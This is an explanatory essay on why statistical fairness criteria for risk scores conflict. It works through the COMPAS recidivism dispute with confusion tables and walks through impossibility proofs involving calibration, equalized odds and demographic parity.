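# Fairness criteria in AI decision systems: why they conflict, and how the conflicts bear on freedom, data protection and accountability

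## Decision systems, four values and the COMPAS dispute

Courts, banks, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use statistical models to help make decisions about individuals. A model uses an institution's records about a person to produce a risk score, a number expressing how likely that person is to have a given outcome, such as a loan default or a new arrest. Someone has to set a rule for using the score, such as refusing loans above one number or considering detention above another, and usually an official applies the rule or departs from it. The term "decision system" covers the model, the rule and the people who set and apply it.

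A large literature in computer science, law and philosophy asks when decision systems are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the start of this literature to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dispute was about which errors to count and what to divide them by, so following it requires some vocabulary.

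### How a score becomes a decision

When setting bail, a court wants to jail as few people as possible before trial without releasing people who will commit crimes. Databases record only what police and courts notice, not every crime, so the system's builders choose a recorded outcome to predict, typically a new arrest or a missed court date. They gather past defendants' ages, criminal histories and sometimes interview answers, along with whether the outcome followed. A statistical procedure finds the combination of facts about a defendant that best predicts the outcome, and the system uses it to score each new defendant. The system flags defendants who score above a chosen threshold, and the court may set them higher bail or hold them. Lending works in much the same way, with repayment as the outcome and refusal as the consequence.

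*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the hidden choices in this sequence. One is to use arrest as a proxy for crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the records will make that group look more criminal than it is. The builders also usually have outcomes only for people who got the favourable decision, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble or a rejected applicant would have repaid. The set of possible decisions is also a choice. A court that can only release, set bail or detain will use a prediction of missed hearings differently from one that can also send text-message reminders or pay for childcare. Statistical tests of fairness usually take all these choices as given and start from the finished scores.

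Choosing the threshold involves a judgment about harm. A low threshold catches more future offenders but also flags more people who would not have reoffended. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone, a range wide enough to justify very different thresholds.

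### Four values

Policy documents say such systems should respect fairness, freedom, personal data and accountability. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists non-discrimination, freedom, autonomy, privacy, data protection and fairness among the values that people who build and run AI should respect, and it calls for human agency and oversight. Its principles also include accountability, according to the summary in AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*. UNESCO's outline of its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists human rights and fundamental freedoms among the universal values, and fairness, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection among the principles.

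Fairness here mostly means that the system treats one group as well as another. The groups usually differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Deleting the trait from the data does not remove its influence. COMPAS does not ask about race, but in the United States poverty, joblessness and prior arrests all vary with it. Each can act as a proxy, a permitted piece of data that carries information about a protected characteristic. *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that opened the dispute, reports that Tim Brennan, a co-founder of the company behind COMPAS, said a score loses accuracy without such items.

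Freedom has two senses here. The first is liberty, which a decision can take away. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge saw that COMPAS had rated Paul Zilly, who was convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, a high risk for violence. The judge rejected a plea deal that included one year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. The second sense is freedom from a machine's decision that one cannot contest. Another Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to eight and a half years, and Loomis argued that using the score violated due process. The company that makes COMPAS does not disclose how it calculates scores, so defendants can learn their scores but cannot check them.

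Data protection concerns what information institutions may collect about people, for what purpose, and who may use it. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. The company, Northpointe, later said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the vast majority of these items measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Checking for fairness also requires sensitive data. Reporters could compare Black and white defendants only because the sheriff's office had recorded everyone's race.

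Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can be challenged on it and bears consequences for it. In Zilly's case, it was hard to say who was responsible. Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that much had he never seen the score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, tried to infer parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data and concluded that the scores may often be miscomputed. Defendants who cannot see the calculation have little chance of catching such errors.

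### The two-by-two table

Almost every statistical criterion of fairness comes from one table that compares predictions with outcomes. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper behind its article. Its reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and birth date to criminal records up to April 2016; in a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as flagged.

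| | Low risk (not flagged) | Medium or high risk (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 true negatives | 1,282 false positives | 3,963 |
| New arrest | 1,216 false negatives | 2,035 true positives | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome (3,251 of 7,214, or 45 percent). Each row gives an error rate. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged (1,282 of 3,963, or 32 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged (1,216 of 3,251, or 37 percent). The flagged column gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest (2,035 of 3,317, or 61 percent).

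The 1,282 false positives are thus the numerator of two different fractions, which even careful writers confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as a share of those predicted to have the trait, but the standard definition is a share of those who do *not* have the outcome. Dividing the false positives by everyone flagged gives 39 percent, which is 100 percent minus the positive predictive value.

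To test for fairness, an analyst draws up one such table for each group and compares them. Demographic parity holds if the system flags the same share of each group. Equalized odds holds if the false positive rate is the same in each group and so is the false negative rate; Chouldechova calls this error rate balance. Predictive parity holds if the positive predictive value is the same. In her notation *Y* = 1 means that the person reoffends, *S* is the score, *s*<sub>HR</sub> the threshold and *R* the group, and the conditions require the following quantities to be equal across groups:

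- demographic parity: P(*S* > *s*<sub>HR</sub> | *R*)
- equalized odds: P(*S* > *s*<sub>HR</sub> | *Y* = 0, *R*) and P(*S* ≤ *s*<sub>HR</sub> | *Y* = 1, *R*)
- predictive parity: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *s*<sub>HR</sub>, *R*)

Calibration within groups needs a table with a column for every score instead of only two columns. It holds if, in every group, a share *s* of the people given a score of *s* have the outcome. For example, seven in ten of the people scored 0.7 in each group must have it. Chouldechova uses a looser version, which requires only that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend in both groups. This version suits COMPAS better because COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, and a 7 was not meant as a 70 percent chance of reoffending.

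Calibration and predictive parity sound alike, but a score can have one without the other. Suppose a system flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9, and in both groups 60 percent of people who score 0.6 and 90 percent of those who score 0.9 have the outcome. If the flagged members of one group are split evenly between the two scores, 75 percent of them will have the outcome. If nine in ten flagged members of the other group score 0.6, only 63 percent will. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but predictive parity fails because a flag is more likely to be correct for the first group.

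Lawyers use the related term disparate impact for a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. In Europe, this is called indirect discrimination. Demographic parity is the closest statistical criterion, but a difference in how often groups are flagged is a difference in burdens only when being flagged has unpleasant consequences. A flag can also bring help, as in probation services that use risk scores to decide who gets extra support.

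### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, published its article in May 2016. It opened with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with juvenile misdemeanours on her record, had picked up a child's bicycle and a scooter with a friend and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. COMPAS scored her 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools, and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in. Two cases prove nothing about a system that scored thousands of people. The argument rests on the separate tables for Black and white defendants, whose counts and rates are these:

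| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

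Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who were not rearrested. White defendants who reoffended had been rated low risk far more often than Black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica called this bias. It also ran a regression, a statistical method for holding other factors constant, and reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex, similar age and criminal history, and the same later arrest record.

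Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered with a 37-page paper, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge. The company pointed to the bottom line of the table, where a flagged defendant had about a 60 percent chance of a new arrest whatever his race, which is roughly predictive parity. The gap in error rates, it wrote in a passage that ProPublica quotes, was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also held that error rates have no practical use for the people who work with the scores. This last point has some merit. A judge with a flagged defendant in front of her can use the fact that about 6 in 10 such people are arrested again, but not a rate calculated among people who will not be rearrested, since she does not know who they are.

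That September, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp added to the case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in a journal of the federal probation service. They applied the standard test for bias in educational and psychological examinations, which checks whether a given score predicts the same result for every group, to a smaller file of 5,278 Black and white defendants. Among those labelled low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 percent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. When a random defendant with a new arrest was compared with a random defendant without one, the first had the higher score 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent among Black defendants. They found no significant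 racial difference in how the score related to later arrest.

Some of Flores and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They complained that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on people awaiting trial, although its recidivism scales were built for people already under supervision. But Broward County was using the scores before trial, so the complaint applies to the county at least as much as to the reporters. They also faulted ProPublica for grouping medium with high risk. When they used the same grouping, they reproduced the gap, with false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. Counting only high scores lowered the rates to 14 and 5 percent, but Black defendants were then nearly three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes the same point.

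The regression is weaker evidence. Flores and colleagues objected that it uses later arrests to explain a score assigned before those arrests. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* also found that what could be inferred about the COMPAS formula conflicted with some of ProPublica's claims about what it contains.

ProPublica sometimes misread its own tables. Its technical reply noted that a flag raised the odds of a new arrest more for white defendants than for Black defendants (by a factor of 2.23 against 1.61), and inferred that a flagged white defendant was therefore more likely to reoffend. That does not follow, because the two groups start from different odds. The bottom row of the table shows the reverse, with new arrests for 59 percent of flagged white defendants and 63 percent of flagged Black defendants. In its July answer, ProPublica described the 1,488 white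 defendants with no new arrest as those "categorized as higher risk". Confusing these groups matters because dividing the false positives by everyone flagged gives 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, which reverses the disparity. ProPublica made a better argument in the same answer, that COMPAS over-predicted new arrests for Black defendants, flagging 59 percent when 51 percent were arrested again, and under-predicted them for white defendants, flagging 35 percent when 39 percent were.

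Flaws in the underlying records affect all these numbers. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's two-year data, so the percentages are better evidence about the dispute than about crime in Broward County. The base rate of 51 percent is also a rate of arrest, and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, noted that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce more arrests for the same conduct. If so, the score could predict arrest evenly and still misjudge how dangerous people are. The results also depend on which groups are compared. COMPAS did badly on the company's own kind of test when women were compared with men, because 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe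 sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

On race, though, both sides had their central figures right. Chouldechova checked the criteria at every possible threshold for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file, whose base rates were 51 and 39 percent respectively. COMPAS was approximately calibrated in her looser sense. It satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher but failed equalized odds at every threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Among those who scored 7, for example, 60 percent of the white defendants and 61 percent of the Black defendants reoffended.

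They also explained how the two findings fit together. If each risk category corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, and one group reoffends more often, then a larger share of that group must fall in the higher categories. Some people in those categories will never reoffend, so a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders are flagged as high risk. Equalizing the errors instead makes the accuracy of a flag differ by race. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that when Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that errors fell equally on both groups, a flag was right 59 percent of the time for white defendants and 69 percent for Black defendants.

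Among the 6,150 Broward County defendants, a COMPAS flag therefore indicated nearly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not. By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers had concluded that no imperfect score could have eliminated both disparities when the groups' base rates of reoffending differed this much.

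## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

The conflict follows from counting people in the two-by-two table, and most of the proofs need only school algebra. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, well before COMPAS, proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold at once. The newer proofs establish exactly which criteria are incompatible and which unusual systems can still satisfy them together.

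### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. In this group *pN* people have the outcome, and the system flags all of them except the share it misses, the false negative rate (FNR). That makes *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. The positive predictive value (PPV) then fixes the number of false positives. If 80 percent of flags are correct, every four true positives come with one false positive, and in general each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The false positive rate (FPR) divides the false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome. *N* cancels, which leaves the equation that Chouldechova published:

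FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other two factors are the same for both, so the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 500 people in A and 200 in B will be arrested again. The system has a PPV of 80 percent and an FNR of 20 percent in both groups. The last column shows the results for group B if the system's false positive rate for B rises to match its rate for A.

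| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 | 640 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The odds of arrest are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so A's false positive rate is four times B's. To equalize the rates, the system has to flag 120 more people in B who will not be arrested, and then only half of the people it flags in B will be arrested.

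Other repairs shift the difference to another measure. If the records allowed such accuracy, the system could lower A's false positive rate to 5 percent while still catching 400 of the 500 future arrests. But then 94 percent of A's flags would be right, compared with 80 percent of B's. Or the system could keep the PPV at 80 percent and the false positive rate at 5 percent in both groups. The equation then allows only 100 true positives in A, so the system would miss 80 percent of future arrests in A and 20 percent in B.

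An imperfect system can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds if it never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is then 100 percent and its FPR is zero in every group, so the equation holds whatever the base rates are. Suppose the system flags 250 of the 500 people in A who will be arrested, 100 of the 200 in B, and nobody else. It satisfies both criteria, although it misses half of the people who will be arrested. Chouldechova states her result without this exception. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the only exceptions are systems with no false positives and systems with no true positives.

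Even this very cautious system treats the groups differently in one respect, the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who will be arrested. This rate is 33 percent in A (250 of 750) and 11 percent in B (100 of 900). It is the counterpart of the PPV, which covers flagged people.

In *The impossibility of “fairness”*, Miconi (2017) also measures how harsh a system is towards a group by dividing the number of people flagged by the number who have the outcome. If base rates differ and the system makes both kinds of error, this ratio must differ between groups whenever the system satisfies equalized odds or equalizes both the PPV and the false omission rate. After the change in the example, the system flags 500 people in A, where 500 are arrested, but 320 people in B, where 200 are arrested.

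A system can still equalize some individual rates of each kind. Before the change, the example system had the same harshness, PPV and FNR in both groups, and only its false positive and false omission rates differed. Miconi identifies this combination as still feasible.

### Calibration and balanced scores

A flag has only two values, and one might hope that a finer score would leave more room. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They asked for three things:

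- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group;
- balance for the positive class, meaning the same for people who do have it.

The two balance conditions are the version of equalized odds for scores. They are weaker than requiring equal error rates at every threshold, because they compare only average scores. A proof that they conflict with calibration therefore also applies to the stricter requirement.

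Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration fixes the sum of the scores. If 100 people in a group score 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding over all the scores, a group's total score equals the number of its members who have the outcome, so its average score equals its base rate *p*. Since a share *p* of the group averages *y* and everyone else averages *x*,

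(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

Each group gives one such equation. For group A, with a base rate of 50 percent, it is *x* = 1 − *y*. For group B, with a base rate of 20 percent, it is *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. Both can hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, and the same is true for any other two unequal base rates. Because scores run from 0 to 1, these averages are possible only if prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring exactly 1 and everyone else scoring exactly 0.

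The proof holds however the scores are produced, whether by software or by a judge's private estimate, and whether or not the method uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must have at least one of three defects: its estimates are too high or too low for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

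The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a system can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score can't be used to tell people apart.

Equal base rates do not guarantee that an informative fair score exists. Suppose half of each group will be arrested. The records split group A into one half with a 90 percent risk and another with a 10 percent risk, but they do not distinguish between people in group B, so everyone in B has a 50 percent risk. The most accurate calibrated score gives future arrestees an average of 0.82 in A and 0.50 in B. Calibration requires a score of 0.5 for everyone in B, so the groups can be balanced only if everyone in A also gets 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an informative fair score exists only if some informative calibrated scores favour one group and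 others favour the other. If everyone with the same record must also get the same score, deciding whether an informative fair score exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

This example also illustrates a conflict that does not depend on base rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if some errors are unavoidable in one of two groups, a system with the same average loss from errors in both must have an overall average loss at least as high as that group's minimum. In the example, the best yes-or-no predictions are wrong for 10 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, so a system that is wrong equally often in both must be wrong for at least half of A.

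Than also argues that learning from a limited number of past cases creates disparity even where perfect prediction is possible in principle. The theorem behind this argument is weaker than the conclusion. It proves only that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of the two groups' errors is at least one quarter. A system that guesses at random meets this bound, because its errors are equal for both groups and the ratio is therefore one.

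### When the criteria hold approximately

Nobody expects real scores to satisfy any criterion exactly, so the theorem would matter little if small tolerances removed the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of *ε*, then either the two base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*) or people with the outcome score at least 1 − *f*(*ε*) on average in each group, where

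*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1 percent, *f* is about 0.105. The base rates of 50 and 20 percent differ by 0.3, which is much more than *f*, so people with the outcome would need an average score of nearly 0.9. With a tolerance of 5 percent, *f* is about 0.32. This is more than the difference between the base rates, so the theorem no longer rules anything out in this example.

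Matsui Smola and Smola derive a simpler bound. For a calibrated score, they multiply the average distance between scores and actual outcomes (0 or 1) in either group by the difference in base rates. The product cannot exceed the larger of the two gaps between the groups' average scores, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it. If both gaps are at most 0.03 and the base rates differ by 0.3, scores must be within 0.1 of actual outcomes on average. If the base rates differ by only 0.12, as for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, the limit rises to 0.25. For comparison, a score of 0.5 for everyone in group A is off by 0.5. The conflict therefore eases as base rates get closer, but when they are far apart, a weak predictor cannot come close to meeting all the criteria.

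Another way to loosen the requirements is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) studied base rate tracking, which requires a group's average score minus its base rate to be the same for every group. In their example, two of three Asian people and one of three Hispanic people have the outcome. Scores of 2/3 for each Asian person and 1/3 for each Hispanic person are calibrated. Adding 1/6 to every score gives 5/6 and 1/2, which breaks calibration but preserves base rate tracking, because both averages are now 1/6 too high.

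The weaker condition turns out to be no easier to combine with balanced scores. In the notation used above, a group's average score is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, so it exceeds the base rate by

*x* − *p*(*x* + 1 − *y*).

Balance requires *x* to be the same in every group, and *y* as well. The excess can then be the same at two different base rates only if *x* + 1 − *y* is zero, which again means *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. A system that exaggerates everyone's risk by the same amount therefore faces the same conflict, even though a score of 0.7 from it does not mean a 70 percent risk.

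Stewart and colleagues add that the result also holds if one divides each group's average score by its base rate and compares the ratios. They omit the proof, and the claim is too strong. The ratio equals *y* + *x*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is the same in both groups whenever *x* is zero, regardless of the value of *y*. The cautious system that flagged 250 people in A and 100 in B, all correctly, is a counterexample. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, the ratio is one half in both groups and the error rates are equal, although the base rates differ and the system misses half of all future arrests.

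### Adding demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with both other criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that each pair of the three criteria conflicts for scores, where demographic parity and equalized odds must each hold at every possible threshold.

| Pair of criteria | What satisfies both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
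| Equalized odds and calibration | Only perfect prediction |
| Demographic parity and calibration | Nothing |

For the first pair, consider a single threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags, or 1 − FNR. The share of a whole group that it flags is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both rates are equal across groups, the shares flagged differ by

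(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

After the change in the example, the difference in flag rates is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, since the system flags 50 percent of A and 32 percent of B. The difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means the system flags people with and without the outcome equally often, as a lottery would. Kleinberg and colleagues mention the conflict between parity and balance without this exception, but a score that is the same for everybody satisfies both.

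*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) works through the same algebra for an imaginary bank that selects mortgage applications for closer study, where selection benefits the applicant. The good applicants, those who would repay on time, make up 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of the 2,000 young workers. The bank could satisfy both criteria by selecting 30 percent of good and bad applicants alike in each group, but its model would then be pointless. If it selected 70 percent of good applicants and 30 percent of bad ones in each group, it would satisfy equalized odds but violate statistical parity, because it would select 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young. If it selected 30 percent of each group while still finding 70 percent of the good applicants in both, it would satisfy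 statistical parity but violate equalized odds, because it would select 10 percent of the bad applicants among experienced workers and 26 percent among the young.

Allowing small violations again permits only limited prediction. For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit on the distance between TPR and FPR in either group. It cannot exceed the sum of the gap in shares flagged and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the difference in base rates. If the base rates differ by 30 points and the two gaps together may not exceed 6 points, the system can flag people with the outcome at most 20 points more often than people without it in the same group. The result also limits a popular repair, in which engineers transform the records to remove all information about group membership and then train any model on the transformed records. When base rates differ, transformed records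 that guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds carry no information about the outcome.

The simplest conflict is between demographic parity and calibration. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, and demographic parity makes the two averages equal, so both can hold only if the base rates are equal. If the base rates are 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, because it flags 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

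This proof does not rule out flagging equal shares of both groups at one chosen threshold. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 200 of whom score 0.8. The rest of group A scores 0.425, and the rest of group B scores 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, the base rates are 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B. A threshold of 0.5 flags 20 percent of each group, and 80 percent of the flags are right in both, so the system satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. However, it misses 340 of the 500 future arrests in A and 40 of the 200 in B. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would break demographic parity, because it would flag everyone in A and nobody new in B.

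### An accounting identity

The theorems so far establish that some violation must occur. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much violation there must be in total. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and they measure two kinds of gap. A calibration gap is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. A balance gap is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. For outcomes that either happen or do not,

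weighted calibration gaps + weighted balance gaps = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between each person's score and outcome, so it is smaller for more accurate scores. The weight of a gap is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by the fraction of those people who are in A and by the fraction who are in B. A gap therefore counts most where there are many people from both groups.

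The proof uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let *Y* be the outcome, *Z* the score, and *G* a number that is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Write *b* for the difference in brackets above. Splitting covariances according to the score and then according to the outcome gives

- Cov(*Y*, *G*) = calibration gaps + Cov(*Z*, *G*)
- Cov(*Z*, *G*) = balance gaps + *b* × Cov(*Z*, *Y*)
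- Cov(*Y*, *G*) = *b* × Var(*Y*)

Combining the three lines shows that the gaps add up to *b* × (Var(*Y*) − Cov(*Z*, *Y*)). For a score that is calibrated overall, Cov(*Z*, *Y*) equals Var(*Z*), and Var(*Y*) − Var(*Z*) is the mean squared error, so the gaps add up to *b* times the mean squared error. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows, because if every gap is zero, either the error or *b* must be zero, and *b* is zero only when the base rates are equal.

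The identity also applies to flags once they are converted into scores. In the example of 2,000 people, the system originally flags 700, of whom 560 will be arrested, so each flagged person gets a score of 0.80. Of the 1,300 people not flagged, 140 will be arrested, so each gets a score of 0.108. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.118. Group A makes up 71.4 percent of the people who will be arrested (500 of 700) and 38.5 percent of those who will not (500 of 1,300), a difference of 0.330. The total is therefore 0.118 × 0.330 = 0.039.

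Calculating from the gaps gives the same answer. The PPV and the FNR are equal in the two groups, so they contribute nothing. The false omission rates are 20 and 5 percent, a gap of 0.15 with a weight of 0.154, which contributes 0.15 × 0.154 = 0.023. The false positive rates have the same gap and weight, but for flags, Elzayn and Goldin also multiply error-rate gaps by the distance between the two scores. That distance is 0.80 − 0.108 = 0.692 here, so the false positive rates contribute 0.15 × 0.154 × 0.692 = 0.016. The next table repeats the calculation after the system raises group B's false positive rate to 20 percent.

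| Contribution to the total | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive values | 0 | 0.029 |
| False omission rates | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| False negative rates | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rates | 0.016 | 0 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Mean squared error | 0.118 | 0.150 |

The change removes the gap in false positive rates, as intended, but the 120 additional false positives make the system less accurate. The total therefore rises by about a quarter, and most of it now comes from the gap in PPVs. An intervention that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only reduce one gap by increasing another. Better predictions reduce the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements.

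That description holds only for the net total, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example, where half of each group will be arrested but only group A's records are informative, the total is zero. But people who will be arrested score 0.32 higher on average in A than in B, and people who will not be arrested score 0.32 lower in A than in B. A member of B who will not be arrested therefore has good reason to complain, even though the total is zero. Elzayn and Goldin say that cancelling does not make the gaps morally acceptable, and that a regulator who cares about the largest single gap should measure it directly.

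### How far the theorems reach

All these proofs rest on assumptions, and relaxing them can remove a conflict. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that earlier theorems applied calibration and equal error rates to the same object, either a score or a flag. They instead require calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions made from those scores at a single cutoff, which is often possible.

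The example after the change already comes close. The system's error rates are 20 percent in both groups, and a flag is right 80 percent of the time in A and 50 percent in B. If the scores match the actual outcome rates, flagged people get 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B, and unflagged people get 0.20 in A and about 0.06 in B. These scores are calibrated within each group, and any cutoff above 0.20 and up to 0.50 reproduces the flags and therefore the equal error rates. A court could apply the same cutoff to everyone without looking at their group, although the scores depend on it.

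Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds for these scores. The scores are calibrated but not balanced, because people who will be arrested have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B. Predictive parity also fails, because flagged people are much more likely to be arrested in A than in B. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates leave the predictive values unequal.

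Their method also depends on the cutoff. They prove that a calibrated score can produce a given set of flags exactly when, in every group, the PPV is at least as high as the cutoff and the false omission rate is below it. The cutoff follows from how the decision-maker weighs errors. A court that considers a wrongful flag one and a half times as bad as a missed arrest should flag people whose risk is at least 60 percent. Group B's PPV of 50 percent is then too low. To still catch 80 percent of future arrests in both groups, the system needs a false positive rate below about 13 percent in both, which requires more informative records.

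The conflict can also be avoided when outcomes come in degrees. Most of the theorems concern yes-or-no outcomes, but a lender may want to predict what share of a loan a borrower will repay. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half, and predicts 75 percent for those who will and 25 percent for the others. Members of one group make up 90 percent of the borrowers who will repay more than half and 10 percent of the rest. Within each of these two sets of borrowers, group membership is unrelated to the share repaid.

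The groups' average repayments are then 70 and 30 percent, and the predictions are far from perfect. But calibration and balance both hold exactly, because borrowers with the same prediction repay the same share on average whatever their group, and borrowers who repay the same share always get the same prediction. The case is artificial, and Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility returns if one group's share of borrowers only rises (or only falls) as repayment increases, and if average predictions never change by more than repayments do. The constructed case breaks the second condition because predictions jump by 50 points when repayment crosses the halfway mark.

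The Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola covers any finite list of criteria that compare two groups' averages of some quantity, such as the share flagged at a threshold. Whenever the groups' records differ in distribution, a system can satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate another one, even when the base rates are equal.

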